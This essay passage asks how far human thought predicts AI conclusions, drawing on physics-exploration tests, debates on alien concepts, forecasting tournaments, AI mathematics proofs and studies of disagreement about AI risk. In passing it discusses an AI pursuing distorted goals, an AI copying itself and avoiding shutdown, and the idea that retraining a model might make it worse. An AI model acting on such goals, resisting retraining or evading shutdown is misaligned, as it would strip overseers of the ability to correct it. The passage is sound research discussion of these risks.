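Models may find it harder still to notice that familiar physics has failed when nobody has warned them. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, put 12 models in simulated rooms where one law had been changed and invited them to explore. GPT-6-Astra discovered the law and supported it with experiments in 16.7% of runs, and the other 11 models never did both. Telling GPT-6-Astra that the laws might be different and giving it a clue raised its success rate to 28.6%. In one room, a red ball that had stopped began to move again by itself.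 GPT-6-Astra put off its planned experiment to investigate, while Gemini 3.7 Flash saw much the same thing and carried on with its plan.

Large models are likely to agree about textbook physics because they are trained on much of the same material, so the small networks are a poor guide to that case. They are a better guide to new phenomena, where several theories may fit the available data and a model's tendencies can determine which one it adopts.

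Large models have an important advantage over the orbit transformer, which could only learn from the data it received. They can design experiments to separate rival theories. In another of the altered rooms, a red ball and a blue ball changed colours when they collided, and changed back when they collided again. Either the balls were exchanging colours, or each was switching between red and blue regardless of the other ball's colour. GPT-6-Astra made two red balls collide. Both stayed red, which ruled out the second explanation.

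## Predicting AI thinking from the course of human thinking

GPT-6-Astra's experiment with two red balls is one that a careful human physicist might also have chosen. Anyone who wants to forecast what AI systems will conclude needs to know how far such resemblances go, because the history of human thought is the longest record we have of how minds learn about the world. Two simple arguments give opposite answers. One starts from the claim that AI concepts are alien:

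1. AI systems will describe the world with concepts very different from ours.
2. Agents with very different concepts draw different conclusions from the same data.
3. Therefore, the course of human thinking is no guide to what AI systems will conclude.

The other starts from the world that people and AI systems share:

1. AI systems and people observe the same world.
2. Capable learners who observe the same world reach the same conclusions.
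3. AI systems learn faster than people.
4. Therefore, AI systems will conclude what people would have concluded, only sooner.

The argument from alien concepts fails where different concepts lead to the same predictions, as they do for players of the number game and of noughts and crosses. It also depends on the further premise that nobody could learn how AI concepts differ from ours. A good dog trainer, for example, can predict what a dog will notice without being able to smell what it smells.

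The argument from a shared world needs further corrections. Physicists who accepted the same experiments still disagreed about whether to accept Bohm's theory or the Copenhagen view, so a shared world does not guarantee agreement about hidden causes. The phrase "only sooner" is justified only if the order of discovery makes no difference, but Fu and colleagues' networks relied on different terms depending on which physical system they were trained on first. None of the premises is about goals, so the argument cannot support any conclusion about what AI systems will want.

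Both arguments leave out the fact that today's language models learn largely from human writing. This makes the models' concepts less likely to be alien. It also means that when a model agrees with people, the agreement may come partly from that writing.

### Yudkowsky and Wentworth on alien concepts

The best-known version of the claim about alien concepts comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist who expects advanced AI to destroy humanity if developers continue on their present course. In 2022 he wrote that an AI's thoughts are not built from human concepts and that it "is utterly alien on a staggering scale". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), John Wentworth, one of the two researchers behind the natural latent theorems, works out what would follow if this were true.

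If a human concept had no translation into an AI's terms, or only one too long for the AI to hold, nobody could reliably tell the AI what to do, because it could not represent what the instruction meant. An AI with the goal of keeping humans alive would pursue its own concept of "humans", and might replace us with something that fitted this concept just as well but needed fewer resources. Wentworth thinks a 99% probability of doom would be reasonable in that case. If most human concepts have fairly short translations, people could give an AI instructions and inspect its thinking, though someone would still have to find methods that work. Wentworth considers this more likely, and puts the probability that Yudkowsky is basically right about concepts at 10% to 20%.

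Yudkowsky replied a day later, more mildly than in the 2022 passage. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, but he expects larger differences in concepts about what an agent can do with things, and the largest in concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings. "Easy to understand", for example, refers to effort, and an AI may have nothing like effort. It might instead sort problems by which of several methods work on them. On this view, human history is a better guide to what AI systems will think about electrons than to what they will think about themselves.

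In *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training a model to predict the writing of many different people should not turn it into something like a person. They give the analogy of an actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a bar will say next. She does not become drunk herself, and if she did, her predictions would get worse, because she might confuse one drunk with another.

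The analogy is a good reason not to infer human feelings or habits of thought from human-sounding text. It is a weaker reason to expect alien concepts, since the actress needs to know a great deal about drunkenness to act drunk. Likewise, a model that predicts human writing well probably has many human concepts available, though it may also use others.

### What convergence depends on

Other critics of natural abstraction attribute convergence to similarities among the learners. An agent with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept of blue, and *Abstractions are not Natural* points out that nobody would count this against the hypothesis. Defenders must therefore mean learners with similar senses. By the same reasoning, the essay argues, they must also mean learners with similar surroundings, memory limits and goals, and a hypothesis with so many conditions is close to trivial.

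In the essay's best example, two agents differ only in their goals. They play a game on a six-by-six grid of pixels, which they can turn black or white. Both see the whole grid, and neither has enough memory for a separate rule about every pixel. Agent A earns a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. Agent B earns a point for each white pixel on the outer rim and each black pixel in the middle square. A would probably come to use the concept "top half" and B the concept "outer rim".

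A defender of the hypothesis replied in the comments that it concerns agents with general abilities. An agent that handles many kinds of tasks will need nearly all the natural abstractions of its environment, because reasoning correctly without them takes vastly more computing power or data. Humans can't see infrared light or radio waves, but they came to use both concepts as their abilities grew. Another reader noted that if A and B played on the same board, A would need the idea of an outer rim to predict B's moves.

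These replies keep the hypothesis from being trivial by making it a claim about very capable agents. Weaker or more specialized agents may then use only some of the natural concepts, and the hypothesis does not specify which. One suggested fix is to show that small changes in goals lead to only small changes in concepts, but according to *Abstractions are not Natural*, no known work does so.

A May 2026 essay, *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, takes a middle position based on an analogy with evolution. Sharks, ichthyosaurs and dolphins evolved much the same shape from very different ancestors because they all needed to swim fast. The shape also depended on having a spine, which evolved only once. Squid, which have no spine, hunt in the same water but look nothing like sharks. The essay argues that concepts likewise converge when similar learners face similar data and pressures, and that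 a change in design or training can break the convergence.

Some of these pressures apply to every learner. Computation always uses resources, so any learner gains by describing the world briefly. A complete physical description of an apple would take about 10²⁵ numbers, but a learner who treats the apple as a single object can predict most of its movements from its position and speed. According to the essay, aliens should therefore discover arithmetic, geometry and solid objects. Aliens of roughly our size should also have concepts like containers and paths, and aliens who studied human data should learn about chairs, money and promises. This implies that the more a concept depends on human life, the more an AI's version of it will depend on human data.

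The essay's main evidence comes from Fort and Lakshminarayanan's multi-resolution image classifiers. An attack made one of them classify an elephant as a dinosaur by turning the elephant green and adding spikes, changes that would also make it look more like a dinosaur to a person. Stronger attacks could still fool these classifiers, so the example is better evidence that design affects a network's concepts than that the right design produces human ones.

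One reader objected that convergent and natural abstractions may not differ much, because the pressures to predict well and save resources are nearly universal. This may be right for learners of unlimited ability. But in the networks people have built, the abstractions clearly depend on design. Liu and colleagues, for example, got a network to switch from ellipses to forces by changing how many past positions it could use. Agreement among today's models therefore cannot show how a very different future system would think.

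### Forecasts of events

Forecasting tournaments compare people and AI systems on events that both can observe. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters from the site Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI bots. A negative score means the bots did worse than the professionals.

| Season | Bots' average score per question against professionals |
|---|---|
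| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one in summer 2026 about 94% of the time. Still, professionals took the top four places in the individual ranking, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 article *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events.

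People and bots can be equally accurate even if they reason differently and make different forecasts. Suppose a person gives a strike a probability of 0.9 and an election upset 0.6, a bot gives them 0.6 and 0.9, and both events happen. Each forecaster has an average squared error of (0.1² + 0.4²)/2 = 0.085, but their forecasts differ by 0.3 for each event. Equal scores guarantee agreement only if both forecasters come close to the best possible forecasts.

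Accounts of how the bots reason also differ. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* says they make sense of data much as people do, but more broadly and quickly. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, describes a larger difference between bots and people. People often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long, while a bot can do a week's analysis in half an hour and base almost every part of a forecast on how often similar things have happened. For one question, the company's bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it checked Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans.

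People and bots may sometimes agree because they draw on the same source. On some questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price in a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. *The copier line* reports that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A person and a bot who both stay close to the price will agree even if neither has formed an independent view. In that case, the human forecast predicts the AI forecast well mainly because the AI has seen a price set by people's bets.

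### Proofs in mathematics

A conclusion is easier to separate from the route to it in mathematics than in forecasting. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that tests every step of a formal proof. People and AI systems that agree on the axioms and the formal statement of a theorem must accept the theorem once the checker has passed its proof, whatever concepts led to it. The argument from a shared world is strongest here, but it leaves open which route an AI will take, because a theorem can have many proofs.

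Recent results strongly support the "only sooner" part of the argument. *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to at least 372 long-standing problems, which its AI agents had found within weeks. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) cites a count that includes 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics among them. But some of the answers were unexpected. According to a summary that Zvi quotes, one result on the colouring of graphs (networks of points and lines) overturned a relationship that had seemed among the most fundamental in the subject. People might eventually have reached the same answer, but their earlier beliefs were a poor guide to it.

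An AI's reasoning can be partly familiar to people even when its conclusion contradicts what they expected. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows hardly faster than n. *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts how an OpenAI model refuted this in May 2026 using powerful results that people had already proved in algebraic number theory. The model constructed sets of points with about n^(1+ε) such pairs, where ε is around 10⁻³⁸. The mathematician Will Sawin soon understood the construction well enough to improve it to about n^1.014.

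OpenAI's October results may have depended more on new ideas. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) credits all the papers with clever new ideas. If that is right, knowing the earlier human work on these problems would not have been enough to predict the proofs.

New ideas need not be alien in the sense Yudkowsky had in mind in 2022. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) discusses the Lean proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that Levent Alpöge obtained with Anthropic models. He has no doubt that mathematicians who came to understand the ideas in the proof could use them to do all sorts of new things. That would require translations of manageable length, and it is less clear how long the translations will take. The proof has 17.4 million lines, which would take about 200 days to read at one line a second without stopping. But formal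 proofs are usually much longer than the ideas behind them, so length alone does not show that the ideas are strange.

Two AI systems can also prove the same theorem differently. The determinant of a square table of numbers adds some products of its entries and subtracts others, and for a two-by-two table it is ad − bc. The permanent adds all of them, which gives ad + bc. Computers can calculate large determinants quickly. In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that no comparably short series of additions and multiplications yields the permanent of an n-by-n table. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof, and OpenAI released another later the same day. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the minimum number of steps that each proof establishes, where c stands for a positive constant:

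Anthropic: exp(c × (log n)^(4/3))

OpenAI: exp(c × (log n)^(5/4))

Both numbers grow faster than any fixed power of n, as the conjecture requires. Because the exponents differ, the two arguments must differ in at least one step, though they may share important ideas. Someone who correctly predicted that AI would prove the conjecture could still have been wrong about how it would do so.

Finished proofs reveal little about how an AI found them, and Hindustan Times notes that OpenAI published its agents' internal reasoning for only ten of the 372 problems. OpenAI also chose the questions, giving its agents about 4,000 problems that human mathematicians had posed. Zvi adds that most solutions came from a single prompt telling the model to solve the problem even if it was open. The results are therefore good evidence that AI systems can answer human questions, but almost no evidence about which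 questions or definitions they would choose themselves. This fits Peirce's prediction that inquirers who ask the same question will reach the same answer, while the stronger claim that they will also arrive at the same concepts remains largely untested.

### Shared beliefs and different goals

In standard decision theory, an agent's beliefs and goals enter its choices separately. The expected value of an action is

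Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

where P gives the agent's beliefs about what will happen and U measures how much it wants each outcome. Evidence changes P. If U describes what the agent ultimately wants, learning more about the world gives it no reason to change U. In the pixel game, A and B agree about the colour of every pixel and the effect of every move, but they want different colours for 18 of the 36 pixels. No further study of the board would reduce that number.

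People who hope that AI systems will come to share human values therefore need more than convergence of beliefs. One hope is that "good" is a natural concept, which a capable learner would find just as it would find temperature. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* notes that some people think models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 have already learned a fairly general concept of good. If that concept is natural, handing important decisions to AI systems would be safer, and trying to retrain them might even make them worse.

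If the concept is only convergent, it may match the human one in ordinary cases but fail in extreme ones. For example, a classifier can label photographs of apples correctly, but if someone uses it to search for the most apple-like image possible, the result may look nothing like an apple to a person. An AI that searched very hard for the outcome that best fitted its concept of good could go wrong in the same way. The essay leaves open which of these descriptions is correct.

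Yudkowsky gives a reason for doubt in his reply to Wentworth, where he classes human values among the concepts that depend heavily on how the thinker works. Wentworth gives two examples in the same discussion: much of what people want concerns their own states, such as being happy or free from pain, and people also want some control over their own futures. A machine whose only aim was to reduce the amount of blue in the universe would need neither idea to describe its goal.

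Lucius Bushnaq, another participant, answered that an AI that has to predict people will need a concept of what they value, including the values they state but fail to live up to, because stated values affect what people say and do. Similarly, knowing the right answer to a mathematics problem helps in predicting students' mistakes. This reasoning depends on human values having something like a right answer. A critic in the discussion doubted that they do, arguing that neither what people say they want nor what they would want after reflection is coherent enough to guide an AI in circumstances far from our own.

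A third possibility, suggested by a reader of *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, is that moral instincts are adaptations to life as an intelligent social primate in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals. Human cultures would then converge on similar ideas of good, while intelligent insects that lived like ants might not share them. This fits Bushnaq's argument if the AI learns about good by studying people, but it gives no reason to expect an AI that learned without human data to arrive at the same idea.

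An accurate concept of good would not make an AI want what is good. An actress can learn to predict what a kind person would say without becoming kind. People understand complete selfishness and complete altruism, though hardly anyone practises either. Yudkowsky and Wentworth disagree about concepts, but both doubt that current training methods can reliably give an AI the goal its builders choose. The history of human morality is therefore a much better guide to what a language model will know about morality than to what a powerful AI would do.

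### Why forecasters of AI disagree

People who forecast the effects of AI have read many of the same papers and watched the same progress, yet they disagree enormously. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute organized an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find the source of their dispute. It published the results in 2024 as "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk". The 22 participants were divided into a concerned group of experts in relevant fields and a sceptical group made up mainly of superforecasters. Over several weeks they read and debated each other's arguments and made forecasts.

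The concerned group gave a probability of 20% to AI causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. The sceptics gave it 0.12%, and neither group moved much towards the other. The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

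This result does not fit the idea that one side had simply missed some evidence or failed to listen. The two groups' views of the next few years were so similar that even the best short-term questions could barely distinguish between them, much as no observation of the planets could distinguish between Tycho's system and Copernicus's. They disagreed less on a broader question, whether AI would have severe effects such as extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics gave this a 30% probability and the concerned group 40%. Part of their dispute was therefore about how soon such harm might come.

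Nobody can yet score forecasts about 2100, but the institute has checked short-term forecasts from a larger tournament it held in 2022. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated progress in AI. For example, superforecasters put the chance of an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts put it at 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. However, participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had no clear relation to how much long-term risk they expected, so the check did not show which side to trust about the end of the century.

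Takahashi's account of AI regulation offers one explanation of how such differences arise. Takahashi describes a person's habits of reasoning by an "inference profile" with four parts, and contrasts two typical profiles:

| Part of the profile | Precautionary | In favour of promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Reference: which grounds count most | Worries that are hard to measure, such as loss of control | Benchmarks, economic statistics and other measurable benefits |
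| Exploration: how many possibilities stay open | Keeps worst cases in view | Concentrates on the most likely course |
| Stabilization: how much it takes to change a rule | Prefers fixed rules | Prefers rules that adapt |
| Horizon: which consequences matter | Lasting harm and loss of trust | The medium-term cost of delay |

Two people who agree about everything that will happen can still reach opposite conclusions about a technology, solely because they give different weight to the future. Suppose they agree that it will bring a benefit worth 10 now and a harm worth 100 in 30 years. If one person discounts the future by 1% a year, the harm counts as 100 × 0.99³⁰, or about 74, which outweighs the benefit. If the other discounts it by 10% a year, the harm counts as only about 4, and the technology looks worthwhile.

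In Takahashi's model, the weight a person gives to a piece of evidence grows exponentially with how easily others can check it, at a rate that varies from person to person. Suppose a benchmark score has a checkability of 0.9, a vague sense of danger has a checkability of 0.1, and the two are equally relevant. A person whose rate is zero gives them equal weight. A person whose rate is 3 gives the benchmark e^(3 × 0.8), or about 11, times as much weight as the sense of danger. The second person may therefore regard as almost worthless the same evidence that the first takes as a serious warning.

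Over time, people with these habits also learn different histories. Someone who has mostly studied successful inventions expects early use to lead to mistakes and then improvement, while someone who has mostly studied disasters expects a lack of regulation to lead to accidents and then distrust. The first may read a report of an AI incident as a routine problem, and the second may read the same report as a sign of deeper weakness. Takahashi recommends looking for observations that the two models would clearly predict differently. The institute's participants tried this for AI risk, and the small effect they expected shows how hard it can be. The inference profile is a scheme for describing disagreements, and Takahashi offers no measurements to show that people's habits divide into these four parts.

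Forecasters may also disagree about what intelligence is. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) distinguishes realists, who treat intelligence as a single capacity that any system may have more or less of, from pluralists, who see many abilities suited to different circumstances. Both know that language models improve steadily as developers make them larger. Realists read this as progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists read it as improvement on particular tests. Realists worry most about a superintelligent system that escapes control. Pluralists worry more about specific harms, such as biased court decisions and lost jobs, and tend to favour separate rules for each use of AI.

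More careful measurement could settle parts of this dispute. Realists have pointed to abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models, and pluralists reply that pass-or-fail tests make the improvement look sudden. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right to pass. If its accuracy on each step rises smoothly from 50% to 80%, then 95%, its chance of passing rises from 0.1% to 11%, then 60%. Researchers can check whether the test caused the apparent jump by scoring each step separately.

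Recent results also bear on how general the abilities of AI systems are. According to Hindustan Times, one OpenAI model solved long-standing problems in fields from algebra to probability, and bots built on language models now forecast world events about as well as the best people. Both results fit the realist reading better than the view that such systems improve only on narrow tasks. A pluralist can still deny that a single scale measures all this. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its average success across all environments, with a weight for each environment:

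intelligence = Σ (weight of environment) × (success in environment)

Oldenburg and colleagues discuss desert ants, which find their way home by tracking distances and directions, a method that would fail in a forest. Suppose an ant scores 0.9 in the desert and 0.3 in the forest, while an animal that steers by landmarks scores 0.5 and 0.6. If the two environments count equally, the ant is more intelligent, by 0.60 to 0.55. If the forest counts for 70%, the other animal is more intelligent, by 0.57 to 0.48. A realist and a pluralist who watched both animals could agree on all four scores, but neither could learn how much the forest should count by watching for longer.
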